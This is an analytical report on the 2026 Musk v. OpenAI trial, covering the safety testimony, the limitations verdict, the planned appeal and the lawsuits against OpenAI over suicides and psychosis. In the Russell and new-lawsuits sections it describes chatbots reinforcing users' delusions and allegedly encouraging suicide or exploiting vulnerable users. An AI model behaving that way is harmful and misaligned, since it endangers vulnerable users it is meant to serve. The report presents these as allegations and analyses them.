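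OpenAI had also obtained much of what it wanted without mentioning a scandal. Because Musk had answered "Yes" about xAI, OpenAI's lawyers could argue that he did not apply his principle to his own company, and Molo could not respond by bringing up Adam Raine. Musk had no equally useful concession from OpenAI, since its leaders had not yet testified.

However, Musk's lawyers would have struggled to use the deaths to support his legal claims, because he did not have to prove that ChatGPT had harmed its users. Evidence about the deaths would have helped him mainly by making jurors angry with OpenAI, and courts exclude evidence to prevent that kind of influence.

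The ruling also helped OpenAI outside the trial. Altman and Brockman were due to testify, and without the ruling Musk's lawyers could have questioned them under oath about deaths linked to ChatGPT. Lawyers for the families could then have used the answers in their own cases. Musk faced a similar but smaller risk, because Ashley St. Clair was suing xAI over Grok's images.

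## What other witnesses and the closing arguments told the jury about safety

In published accounts of the trial, Stuart Russell, Musk's AI expert, came closer than any other witness to the subject of Musk's remark. He told jurors that AI systems can reinforce delusions. Several of the plaintiffs suing OpenAI say ChatGPT reinforced their own delusions or those of a relative. The other witnesses mostly brought up safety to show that Altman had been dishonest, or that Musk cared less about safety than he claimed.

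### Russell's testimony on 4 May

Musk's lawyers had planned to call Russell on 30 April, but Gonzalez Rogers sent the jury home early that day, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). He testified the following Monday. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's only expert witness at the OpenAI trial* describes his job as explaining AI and establishing that it was dangerous enough to worry about. Despite that title, Musk's side called a second expert, on nonprofits, three days later. Russell and Musk had both signed the 2023 pause letter that led to Musk's remark about suicide in his deposition.

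Ortutay and O'Brien report Russell's fee as $5,000 an hour, while The Verge's *We now have a very boring expert witness testifying to AI risks* gives it as $4,000 an hour for the first 40 hours and $1,500 an hour after that.

Musk's lawyers had allotted 30 minutes to questioning him. He began with risks to individuals, according to *Individual vs. systemic risk* (2026), a post from The Verge's live coverage. He said that algorithmic discrimination was "much more widespread" than people expect, and that AI systems might reinforce "delusional beliefs", for example that Vladimir Putin is an alien. He then turned to risks to society, such as job losses, and said that computer science students were already having trouble finding work.

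OpenAI's lawyers objected that this was speculation, and the judge told Musk's lawyer to move on. When the lawyer asked about jobs again, the judge sustained another objection. Russell also mentioned Mythos, a model that the AI company Anthropic had restricted in April because of its hacking ability. The judge struck that from the record as outside the scope of his testimony. After 20 minutes, The Verge's reporter thought almost nothing Russell had said was specifically about OpenAI.

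His next argument, which was more relevant to the lawsuit, was that competition keeps companies from stopping to solve the safety problem, even though some of their employees would like to. "Each company individually feels it needs to be in this race," he said, in a passage quoted in The Verge's *Sure is lucky that mentions of Grok's safety issues got limited*. He also told the court that whichever company developed AGI first would have a very big advantage and pull further ahead of everyone else.

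Musk's lawyers needed Russell's testimony to connect safety with OpenAI's mission. If the founders promised to put safety first, and the race for AGI prevents companies from doing so, then joining the race looks like a breach. But Russell was describing the effect of competition, whereas Musk's complaint was about profit. A nonprofit would also have a reason to hurry if it believed that whoever reached AGI first would dominate everyone else. Musk had founded OpenAI to compete with Google, so it faced this pressure from the start.

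In cross-examination, OpenAI's lawyers established that Russell had not evaluated the company's corporate structure or its specific safety policies. He could therefore explain to jurors why an AI company might neglect safety, but he could not tell them whether OpenAI had done so.

They also used his past statements about open-source AI. According to The Verge's *Oh now we have some meat*, he had told the US Senate that "if we open-source AI systems that are unsafe, we dramatically increase the risks". On the stand he agreed that publishing a model can make it easier for others to remove its safeguards, and said that publishing one "requires additional and very stringent safety measures".

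That answer hurt Musk's case more than the one about OpenAI's policies. Musk's side said he had given money for AI that was both safe and open source, but his own expert said the two aims can conflict. OpenAI could argue that keeping its models closed served safety. But Russell had not said that open source was always unsafe, and a company can also keep its models closed for commercial reasons.

### "Delusional reinforcement"

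A drawing of the trial by the courtroom artist Lance Jackson shows the judge and a witness, with the words "Delusional reinforcement" written on it. It is reproduced in *The billionaires' duel at the courthouse* (2026), an anonymous August essay in the Oakland Review of Books. The caption does not name the witness, but it was very probably Russell, since the phrase closely matches what he said on 4 May about AI reinforcing delusional beliefs.

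The jury was present for that testimony. Russell was answering questions from Musk's lawyer, and TechCrunch describes him as speaking to jurors. The objections The Verge describes came later, when he had moved on to jobs and cyberattacks, so the jury seems to have been free to consider what he said about delusions. Ortutay and O'Brien report a second comment, or perhaps a fuller version of the same one, in which Russell's list of dangers included emotional attachments that take some chatbot users "down a spiral of psychosis".

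Delusions and emotional attachment are central to the lawsuits against OpenAI. A chatbot reinforces a delusion when it agrees with a mistaken belief and elaborates on it. The user then becomes more confident, and the chatbot has more to agree with in its next reply. Jacob Irwin and Allan Brooks say this happened to them, and Joe Ceccanti's wife says it happened to him before he died. A juror who had read about those cases could easily have thought of them while Russell was speaking.

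Russell's testimony supports only a small part of Musk's claim that people had killed themselves "because of ChatGPT". He said only that AI systems can reinforce delusions. None of the reports describes him linking ChatGPT to delusions or mentioning suicide. His example about Putin also sounds more comic than dangerous.

Russell's testimony did not favour Grok either, since any chatbot that tends to agree with its users, including Musk's, could reinforce a delusion. The Verge's reporter remarked that Russell would have been the person to ask about Grok's antisemitic posts and sexual images if the judge had not limited questions about product safety.

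### Mira Murati and the safety board

Musk's strongest safety evidence about OpenAI itself concerned a review that Altman allegedly said was unnecessary. On 6 May jurors watched a video deposition by Mira Murati, who was OpenAI's chief technology officer until 2024 and now runs a competitor, Thinking Machines Lab. *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words* (Peters, 2026) reports her testimony that Altman had told her OpenAI's legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the deployment safety board, an internal body that reviews models before release. When a lawyer asked whether Altman had been telling the truth, she said no.

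Murati checked with Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as its general counsel, and found that Kwon's account did not match Altman's. She had the board review the model anyway, as a precaution.

Peters wrote that, according to Murati, Altman had lied. The answers Peters quotes show that Altman's statement was false, but not that Altman knew it was, since he might have misunderstood his lawyers. Futurism's *Under Oath* was more careful, writing that Altman had "incorrectly told her" about the clearance. But Murati also agreed with descriptions of Altman as undermining her and setting executives against one another, which makes it harder to assume he made an innocent mistake.

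Musk's side could use Murati's testimony to attack Altman's honesty and, less directly, OpenAI's commitment to its mission, but not to show that OpenAI had released a dangerous product, because in her account the safeguard worked. Murati said her criticism of Altman was "completely management related". She also criticised the directors for firing him in November 2023, and said OpenAI was then "at catastrophic risk of falling apart".

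### What the former directors knew

Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the directors who removed Altman, testified about how little they trusted him, according to Business Insider's *Sam Altman had a bad day in court*. Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* reported that former directors told jurors the board had acted because of a "pattern of behavior related to his honesty, candor and resistance to board oversight".

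Safety came up because the nonprofit's directors were supposed to supervise the company that made the products. In video testimony that jurors saw on 7 May, McCauley said that this supervision depended on the chief executive telling the directors what was going on. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she said, according to Piedmont Exedra, a local news site. She was worried because the stakes for AI safety "were going to get a lot higher".

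One of her examples was that Altman had not told the board about the decision to release ChatGPT to the public, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*. She also described how Altman had falsely told another director that she wanted to remove Toner, who had published a paper implicitly criticising OpenAI's approach to safety, from the board.

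The directors did not know about the launch beforehand, so they could not ask whether the product was ready. That is a serious criticism of how OpenAI was run, but it is not evidence that the product later harmed anyone, and a fully informed board might have approved the same launch. GPT-4o, the model the families blame, came out in May 2024, six months after McCauley resigned.

Reports of the testimony also mix up two incidents. In one, Microsoft released a version of GPT-4 in India through its search engine, Bing, before OpenAI's safety board had evaluated it. In the other, Altman wrongly said that GPT-4 Turbo did not need the board's review. Business Insider combines them, reporting that McCauley said Altman made the false statement before GPT-4 Turbo's "launch in India". The two are probably separate, because the model in India was released without a review, while Murati said she had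 made sure that GPT-4 Turbo got one.

David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified as a paid expert for Musk's side on how nonprofits should operate. Molo asked him to assume certain facts and say whether they fitted normal practice. One assumption, according to Piedmont Exedra, was that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely told others that it didn't need one. Schizer replied that a board could not accept such conduct, even if the model turned out to be safe.

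His opinion depended on the facts Molo gave him. If Murati was talking about the same model, the first half of the assumption was wrong, because the model did go through the board. That would not affect the second half, about the false statement, or the criticism of the release in India.

Schizer said that OpenAI had promised to put safety before profits, and that "what matters is the process issue". Musk took nearly the opposite approach in his deposition, judging the two chatbots by whether anyone had died. Schizer's test suits a charity case better because directors must do their job properly whether or not harm follows. It also let Musk's lawyers criticise OpenAI's handling of safety without discussing the families' cases.

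### Rosie Campbell and the comparison with xAI

Rosie Campbell, who worked at OpenAI from 2021 to 2024, testified in person on 7 May. Her team had prepared for the risks of AGI, while another team, Superalignment, worked on keeping very capable AI under human control. She told jurors that OpenAI had become more focused on products and had closed both teams. About half of her team left the company rather than take other jobs there. Piedmont Exedra reported that she said OpenAI would find it hard to achieve its mission without such work.

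Musk's lawyers offered this as evidence that OpenAI had abandoned its mission, and it supports that claim better than Murati's testimony does, because closing two safety teams was a decision about what the company would spend money on. But other people at OpenAI may have continued some of the work, and neither team was mainly concerned with how ChatGPT talks to a suicidal teenager. Campbell's team was particularly worried about a few companies gaining too much power.

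She also said that the GPT-4 model released in India had not posed a huge risk, but that OpenAI needed to set good precedents before its technology became more powerful. She had signed the 2023 staff letter asking for Altman's return because she feared that OpenAI's employees would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she thought would care even less about safety.

When OpenAI's lawyers cross-examined her, she acknowledged that building AGI probably required a great deal of money, according to TechCrunch. This supported OpenAI's reason for seeking investors. Piedmont Exedra reports that she also distinguished the computing power needed for commercial products from that needed for the mission.

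Then they asked her about Musk's company, xAI. She was Musk's witness and had left OpenAI because of her concerns about safety, but she told the jury that in her "speculative opinion" OpenAI's approach to safety was better than xAI's. In his deposition, Musk had mentioned suicide to suggest the reverse.

The admission was embarrassing for Musk but weak as evidence. Campbell had not worked at xAI, and "speculative" was a fair description of her opinion. She was also comparing the companies' general approaches, so she could have been right even if ChatGPT had caused deaths and Grok had caused none. Her answer mattered to the lawsuit mainly because it bore on Musk's motive. Jurors might doubt that he was suing to protect the public from careless AI if his own company was more careless.

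### Josh Achiam, the insult and the trophy

OpenAI's lawyers attacked the same motive during cross-examination by confronting Musk with having called the company's safety team "jackasses" when he was at OpenAI. *Elon Musk's 7 biggest stumbles on the stand at OpenAI trial*, an Ars Technica article, listed this and his answer about "safety cards" as two moments when he seemed disingenuous.

Josh Achiam, an OpenAI researcher, later told the jury that Musk had called him a jackass when he raised an objection about safety. The jury did not see a trophy commemorating the episode, but that probably made little difference, since Achiam could describe the insult himself and the trophy would mostly have added ridicule.

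The story contradicted Musk's portrayal of himself as the founder who worried most about AI. If he had insulted a colleague for raising a safety concern, jurors could reasonably wonder how he would treat such concerns at a company he controlled. But people who care about safety can lose their tempers over a particular objection, or think it's a bad one. The incident also took place years before ChatGPT and Grok existed, so it had no bearing on which chatbot was safer.

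### Altman on safety and control

By the time Altman testified on 12 May, much of the case depended on whether jurors trusted him or Musk. Gonzalez Rogers had said the week before that whom they believed would decide the outcome, according to Bloomberg's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026).

On safety, Altman mainly argued that nobody should control AGI alone. He testified that in 2017 Musk accepted a for-profit company but wanted a majority of the shares and control over it. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), Musk had said his control would be temporary, but Altman did not believe him. Altman also said Musk wanted his children to inherit control, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*. Brockman had given similar testimony the week before, recalling that Musk said people "needed to know he was in charge".

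OpenAI used this testimony to explain why Musk had left and eventually sued. The testimony also gave jurors an alternative to Musk's view of what the mission required. Safety depended on keeping investors from profiting in Musk's account and on keeping power out of one man's hands in Altman's, though the founders could have wanted both.

Altman said that only a for-profit structure could raise enough money to develop AI that was both safe and powerful. He told jurors that the OpenAI Foundation, whose stake in the company was worth about $200 billion, had begun to fund research on AI "resilience", or ways to protect people as the technology advances. This was the closest his reported testimony came to discussing how to protect the public from harm, but it concerned what a charity might do in future and did not address the families' complaints about what ChatGPT had already done.

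Molo opened his cross-examination by asking, "Are you completely trustworthy?" Altman said he believed so. Asked whether he always told the truth, he said he typically did but had told the occasional lie, according to Daily Journal's *Musk lawyer presses Altman on honesty in OpenAI trial testimony* (2026). Molo listed Murati, Toner, McCauley and Sutskever as people who had testified that Altman lied to, misled or deceived them. Altman replied that he was not aware of what they had said but disagreed with it. He attributed his 2023 removal to miscommunication and a breakdown in trust.

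Molo also challenged the argument about control. Altman ran the company and sat on the nonprofit board that could dismiss its chief executive, so Molo asked whether he would ever fire himself. "I have no current plans to do so," Altman joked. In 2023, Altman had made the old board's departure a condition of his return. McCauley had told jurors that it was "very suboptimal" for decisions to come down to one chief executive when the public good was at stake. Altman's objection to Musk's plan was sound, but the events of 2023 suggested that OpenAI had not fully solved the problem of control either.

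Neither the Daily Journal's account nor The Mendocino Voice's mentions any question about people who had died after using ChatGPT, so Altman seems to have finished his main testimony without having to discuss the wrongful-death suits.

### The closing arguments on 14 May

Molo gave the closing argument for Musk, and Sarah Eddy and William Savitt answered for OpenAI. The safety evidence was relevant to some of the questions jurors had to answer but settled none of them.

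The testimony of Schizer and Campbell helped Musk most on whether OpenAI had kept to its charitable purpose. It helped less with the earlier question of whether his gifts had come with conditions, because the incidents they described happened after he had stopped giving. OpenAI could also point out that a company can break its own safety rules without breaking a promise to a donor.

The evidence about Altman's honesty may have been more useful to Musk because it could help explain why he waited so long to sue. In September 2020, almost a year before the cut-off date for his main claim, Musk posted that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft". When Microsoft's lawyer showed him the post, Musk said Altman had later reassured him that OpenAI was still pursuing its mission. A juror who believed that Altman told people what they wanted to hear might accept that explanation more easily.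 But Murati's and McCauley's examples came from later years and concerned other people, so they could not show what Altman had told Musk in 2020 or whether Musk should have believed it.

OpenAI's lawyers could question Musk's motive without defending ChatGPT. Jurors had heard Musk admit that profit created a safety risk at xAI, and Campbell say that xAI's approach was probably worse than OpenAI's. Achiam's story and Altman's testimony about control supported the same argument.

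Lawyers are supposed to base a closing argument on the evidence the jury has heard. No published account describes a witness telling jurors that a person died because of ChatGPT, so Molo had no proper basis for arguing that anyone had. He could have reminded them of Russell's testimony about delusions, but Russell had not connected it with ChatGPT or with a death.

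## The verdict and what has followed since May 2026

On 18 May 2026 the jury found that Musk had sued too late. The verdict depended on what he knew, or should have known, before ChatGPT existed, so it could not show whether his remark about suicide was right. Musk said he would appeal. Meanwhile, more families and users have sued OpenAI over deaths and psychological harm.

### Less than two hours

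WNYC's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* reports that jurors began deliberating at 8:30 that Monday morning and that at 10:23 the courtroom deputy handed Gonzalez Rogers a note saying they had finished. She was already hearing evidence on remedies. Musk's damages expert, C. Paul Wazzan, had been testifying for about an hour and had traced $134 billion of OpenAI's value to Musk's donations, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026), but the verdict made his calculation irrelevant.

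The jury of six women and three men unanimously found that the claims for breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment were brought too late. The jurors answered only two of the eight questions on the verdict form, according to MLex's *Jury in Musk, OpenAI trial files verdict form with US court* (2026). MLex's summary also says the jury found that OpenAI and its leaders "did not breach" the trust, but this is wrong because the jurors stopped before reaching that question.

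Reports disagree about why the claim against Microsoft failed. Piedmont Exedra's *The jury leaves us hanging* (2026) says that Microsoft could not be liable for helping with a breach once the main breach claim had failed. Daily Journal and SFist (2026) say that the jury found the claim against Microsoft was also filed too late. The first explanation fits the verdict form better, since a separate finding on Microsoft's deadline would presumably have required a third answer.

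Gonzalez Rogers immediately adopted the advisory verdict and dismissed the claims. She said there was "a substantial amount of evidence to support the jury's finding" and that she had been "prepared to dismiss on the spot" (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). In January she had refused to end the case on the same ground. The two decisions are consistent because a judge has to leave real factual disputes for trial, and by May she had heard the evidence and could weigh it herself.

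### The deadlines and the post of September 2020

According to Finet's *Jury Finds Elon Musk Waited Too Long to Sue OpenAI*, Musk had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two years to sue for unjust enrichment. (The Ringer (2026) reverses the two periods.) The cut-off dates were therefore 5 August 2021 for the first claim, 5 August 2022 for the second, and 14 November 2021 for the claim against Microsoft.

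The test included what Musk should have known, so jurors could find against him without deciding that he had actually understood what OpenAI was doing. They needed to find only that a reasonable person with his information would have realised it.

Musk answered that nothing had gone wrong by those dates. He testified that Microsoft's investments in 2019 and 2021 were compatible with a charity because OpenAI had capped investors' returns, though he said a cap could be so high that it was no limit. He said he changed his mind in 2022, when he heard that Microsoft was preparing to invest $10 billion and concluded that it must expect a large profit. The month mattered for the unjust-enrichment claim, which would have been too late if he had made this discovery in July 2022 but not if he had made it in September. The deal closed in January 2023, which makes a date late in 2022 plausible.

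One of Musk's own posts was strong evidence against this account. On 22 September 2020, OpenAI announced that it had given Microsoft an exclusive licence to GPT-3, a predecessor of the model behind ChatGPT. Two days later, Musk replied to critics of the deal on Twitter that it seemed "like the opposite of open" and that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft".

The Mendocino Voice reported that before showing jurors the thread, Microsoft's lawyer, Russell Cohen, had Musk acknowledge earlier testimony that he was "literal" and "said what he meant". Cohen then asked him to agree that by 24 September 2020 he had fully understood that Microsoft had captured OpenAI. Musk said he had meant the words when he wrote them, but that Altman had later reassured him that OpenAI was free to release its technology, and Cohen stopped there.

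The post came more than ten months before the earliest of the three cut-off dates. It also concerned one of the conditions Musk said he had attached to his funding, that OpenAI stay open source. If an exclusive licence was "the opposite of open", he had publicly described what looked like a breach of that condition almost four years before he filed the federal suit.

Musk's general answer to evidence of his early suspicion was to tell jurors that thinking "someone might steal your car is not the same as someone stealing it". That works for his worries in 2017, when the others were still discussing a for-profit company, but less well for the post, where he wrote that Microsoft had already captured OpenAI. His better argument was that Altman had talked him out of his suspicion, but this required jurors to believe both that Altman had reassured him and that it was reasonable for him to stop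 investigating.

The post may not have decided the case. OpenAI had publicly announced its for-profit subsidiary in 2019, and Musk had discussed such a company with his co-founders two years earlier. Jurors did not have to give reasons. *Elon Musk said Sam Altman ‘stole’ a non-profit*, a news analysis that a blog appears to have reposted in May, says none of them had spoken about how they reached their verdict.

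### Why the verdict says nothing about ChatGPT

Courts can reject a late case without deciding who was right, so a finding that Musk should have known of a claim by August 2021 does not mean the claim had merit. Molo argued in closing that OpenAI abandoned its commitment to safety after the 2023 Microsoft deal, but the jurors never had to decide whether that was true.

All three cut-offs also fell before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Adam Raine did not begin using it regularly until September 2024. ChatGPT's conversations with users therefore could not have helped jurors decide what Musk should have known in 2021.

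Both sides nevertheless treated the verdict as more than a ruling about dates. In a post quoted by The American Bazaar, Musk wrote that Altman and Brockman had undoubtedly enriched themselves by stealing a charity and that "the only question is WHEN they did it!" But for three weeks the two sides had mainly disputed whether they did it at all. OpenAI's Savitt said the jury had found that Musk's stories were "just that: stories, not facts", and described OpenAI as a mission-driven nonprofit. The jury had rejected Musk's timeline but made no finding on OpenAI's devotion to its mission.

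### "Technical" or "substantive"

Musk called the result a "calendar technicality", and Molo called the defence "technical". Savitt replied that the decision was "a substantive one" and that Musk had been "sitting on" his claims to use them as a weapon against a competitor. The deadline protects people who spend money and make plans on the assumption that nobody objects. Unwinding OpenAI's restructuring in 2026 would have affected investors and employees who joined long after 2019. But jurors could find the claims late without accepting Savitt's explanation or deciding whether Musk delayed out of malice, inattention or trust in Altman.

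The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026) reported that Musk also attacked Gonzalez Rogers. He called her a "terrible activist Oakland judge" who had used the jury as a "fig leaf", and said her decision gave people a "free license to loot charities" as long as they could hide the looting for a few years. The last complaint misdescribes the time limit for suing, which does not start to run if a charity's leaders hide their wrongdoing well enough that a donor could not reasonably discover it. Musk lost because the jury decided that he could have discovered his claim earlier.

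Some observers thought neither side came out of the trial well. Before the verdict, Bloomberg Government's *Musk v. OpenAI Leaves Both Sides Bruised* (2026) reported the journalist Max Chafkin's view that both sides seemed to be surrendering the "moral high ground". James Rubinowitz, who teaches AI in litigation at Cardozo School of Law, told Piedmont Exedra that OpenAI's victory left "the worst documentary evidence about its governance" permanently in the public record. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, said the trial was a reminder of how much depends on "a remarkably small group of powerful tech figures and their personal rivalries".

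Piedmont Exedra tied the criticism most directly to safety. It cited Musk's "jackass" insult to a safety researcher, his for-profit work on AGI, and the fact that Altman now chairs the boards of both the nonprofit and its for-profit company. The two boards differ by only one member, so the nonprofit is unlikely to overrule the company.

This last point matters more for safety than Musk's insult does, because it concerns who could stop OpenAI from releasing a product today. The charge of hypocrisy is a reason not to rely on either man's assurances, but it can't show which chatbot gives a suicidal user better answers, because a leader's sincerity doesn't determine how careful his company is.

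Bay City News, whose article Piedmont Exedra had republished, also gave OpenAI's ChatGPT and Musk's Grok the jury instructions, the verdict form and more than 30 of its reporters' articles, and asked each to act as a juror. ChatGPT ruled for Musk and found his suit timely, while Grok ruled against him on everything. The result is weak evidence about whether Musk sued in time, because the chatbots read news coverage instead of the trial record and Bay City News reported only one verdict from each.

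### Musk's appeal

Musk announced that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. One of his lawyers, Marc Toberoff, described the plan in one word, "appeal". The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026) reports only the announcement, although its headline implies that he had already filed. Published reports up to early December 2026 do not appear to record a notice of appeal in this case.

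The reason may be procedural. In federal court, a party usually cannot appeal until the trial judge has resolved every claim, unless the judge allows an earlier appeal on some of them. Musk's antitrust claims and OpenAI's counterclaims were still outstanding after the verdict. Molo said he expected to ask Gonzalez Rogers for permission to appeal before those were resolved.

Musk's company xAI had separately sued OpenAI over trade secrets. Stempel (2026) reports in *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* that a federal judge dismissed that suit on 15 June. xAI then filed a notice of appeal with the Ninth Circuit, according to MLex's *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). That appeal has no bearing on whether Musk sued in time over OpenAI's charitable status.

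An appeal over the verdict would be difficult. Gonzalez Rogers pointed out that the timing question was factual, and appeals courts rarely overturn a trial court's factual findings. Shubha Ghosh, a law professor quoted in Syracuse University College of Law's *He Took Too Long*, said it was "a very rare circumstance" for such rulings to be open to appeal, because the rule is usually clear. The jury was advisory, so Musk would formally be challenging the judge's decision, but she too had found the evidence substantial.

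Musk would have a better chance of overturning the verdict if he could show a legal error, for example that the judge misstated what starts the limitations period. Her limits on safety evidence would be a poor ground for challenging the verdict. Even if she was wrong to exclude Stuart Russell's opinion about catastrophe, that opinion had no bearing on what Musk should have known in 2021.

The court is no more likely to examine ChatGPT's safety when it considers the antitrust claims. MLex reported that Musk's lawyers were preparing for a possible second phase on those claims, but it thought the trial had not made them easier to prove. Witnesses had described intense competition among AI companies, and the judge said one lesson of the trial was that "there is a lot of competition in this particular industry".

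The posts by Musk that The Decoder, The American Bazaar and The Philadelphia Inquirer quote about the verdict concern charity, the calendar and the judge. None repeats his comparison of Grok and ChatGPT. The Inquirer's article, an Associated Press analysis, mentions mental health only as one of several unresolved questions in the background of the trial.

### New lawsuits over ChatGPT

California state courts are handling many of the cases that do concern ChatGPT's effects. In February 2026 a judge ordered twelve cases against OpenAI to be coordinated, according to The National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). They came from Los Angeles, San Francisco, Alameda and San Diego counties, and Tech Justice Law's *Case Update* reports that they will now proceed together in San Francisco. The judge found that the cases raised common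 questions of law and fact.

Coordination lets one judge handle disputes that would otherwise come up in each of the twelve cases, such as which internal documents OpenAI must hand over. The plaintiffs' claims remain separate, and coordination does not decide whether any of them is right. Not all of the twelve cases involve a death. The order, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), covers the suits over Zane Shamblin and Joe Ceccanti, who died, and the suit of Hannah Madden, who is alive and says ChatGPT encouraged her delusions.

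Plaintiffs have continued to file lawsuits. A Canadian mother sued in June over her daughter's suicide, according to Law360's *OpenAI Hit With Another Suit Claiming ChatGPT Aided Suicide*. The man with bipolar disorder who says ChatGPT encouraged him to attempt suicide sued in San Francisco in July. In October, Tech Justice Law (2026), one of the groups behind the November 2025 suits, announced three more. The table lists what the plaintiffs allege.

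| Filed in 2026 | Person allegedly harmed | Allegation |
|---|---|---|
| June | A Canadian woman's daughter (died) | ChatGPT aided her suicide |
| July | A California man with bipolar disorder | ChatGPT deepened his delusions and encouraged a suicide attempt, which he survived |
| October | Mathias Habib, 15 (died) | Months of philosophical conversations with ChatGPT persuaded him that he could not have a good life |
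| October | Mariah Hill | ChatGPT exploited her longing to communicate with a loved one who had died, and she developed psychosis |
| October | Garrett Works | ChatGPT exploited his wish for a reliable source of information, and he developed psychosis |

In the Raine case, OpenAI stressed that Adam had told ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts that predated his use of it. In the Habib case, Mathias's lawyers say that he had no history of mental illness and that a police investigation found no family or emotional cause for his death. They also say ChatGPT started the philosophical conversations unprompted. If the records support these claims, OpenAI will find it harder to attribute his death to a pre-existing illness.

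But ruling out the causes that police looked for still leaves possible causes other than ChatGPT. A teenager can hide distress from his family, and the lawyers' announcement is one side's summary. The conversations will be better evidence, especially if they show how his views changed over the three months. The announcement also does not give the date of his death, so readers can't tell whether he died before or after OpenAI introduced the parental controls and other changes of autumn 2025.

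The new suits make Musk's accusation against ChatGPT more plausible, though they do not prove it. Adam Raine, the four people in the November 2025 suits, the Canadian woman's daughter and Mathias Habib bring the number of suicides to seven. If, for illustration, each family had a 20% chance of being right that ChatGPT contributed substantially to the death, and the cases were independent, the chance that at least one family was right would be 1 − 0.8^7, or about 79%.

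This calculation overstates how much each new case adds, because the cases are not fully independent. Several share lawyers, concern similar design features and depend on the same disputed idea of how a chatbot affects a vulnerable person. If judges or juries reject that idea in one case, the others become less likely to succeed.

A settlement would not establish whether ChatGPT caused a death either, since defendants often pay to avoid the cost and risk of a trial without admitting wrongdoing. A ruling that let a case go to trial would establish only that the family's claims were sufficient to be tried.

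### The other half of the remark

The lawsuits by Ashley St. Clair and the state of New Mexico concern sexual images, so even complete victories would not disprove Musk's claim that "nobody" has killed themselves because of Grok. A family's lawsuit blaming Grok for a suicide would cast doubt on the claim, and a finding that Grok had contributed to the death would disprove it.

The ChatGPT cases now involve seven suicides instead of five, so an absence of Grok cases would count slightly more in Grok's favour than it would have in February. If the two chatbots were equally dangerous per user, and still assuming that ChatGPT has 20 times as many users, one would expect 0.35 Grok cases. The chance of seeing none would be about 70%, compared with 78% when the count was five, so this would still be the most likely result even if Grok were no safer than ChatGPT.
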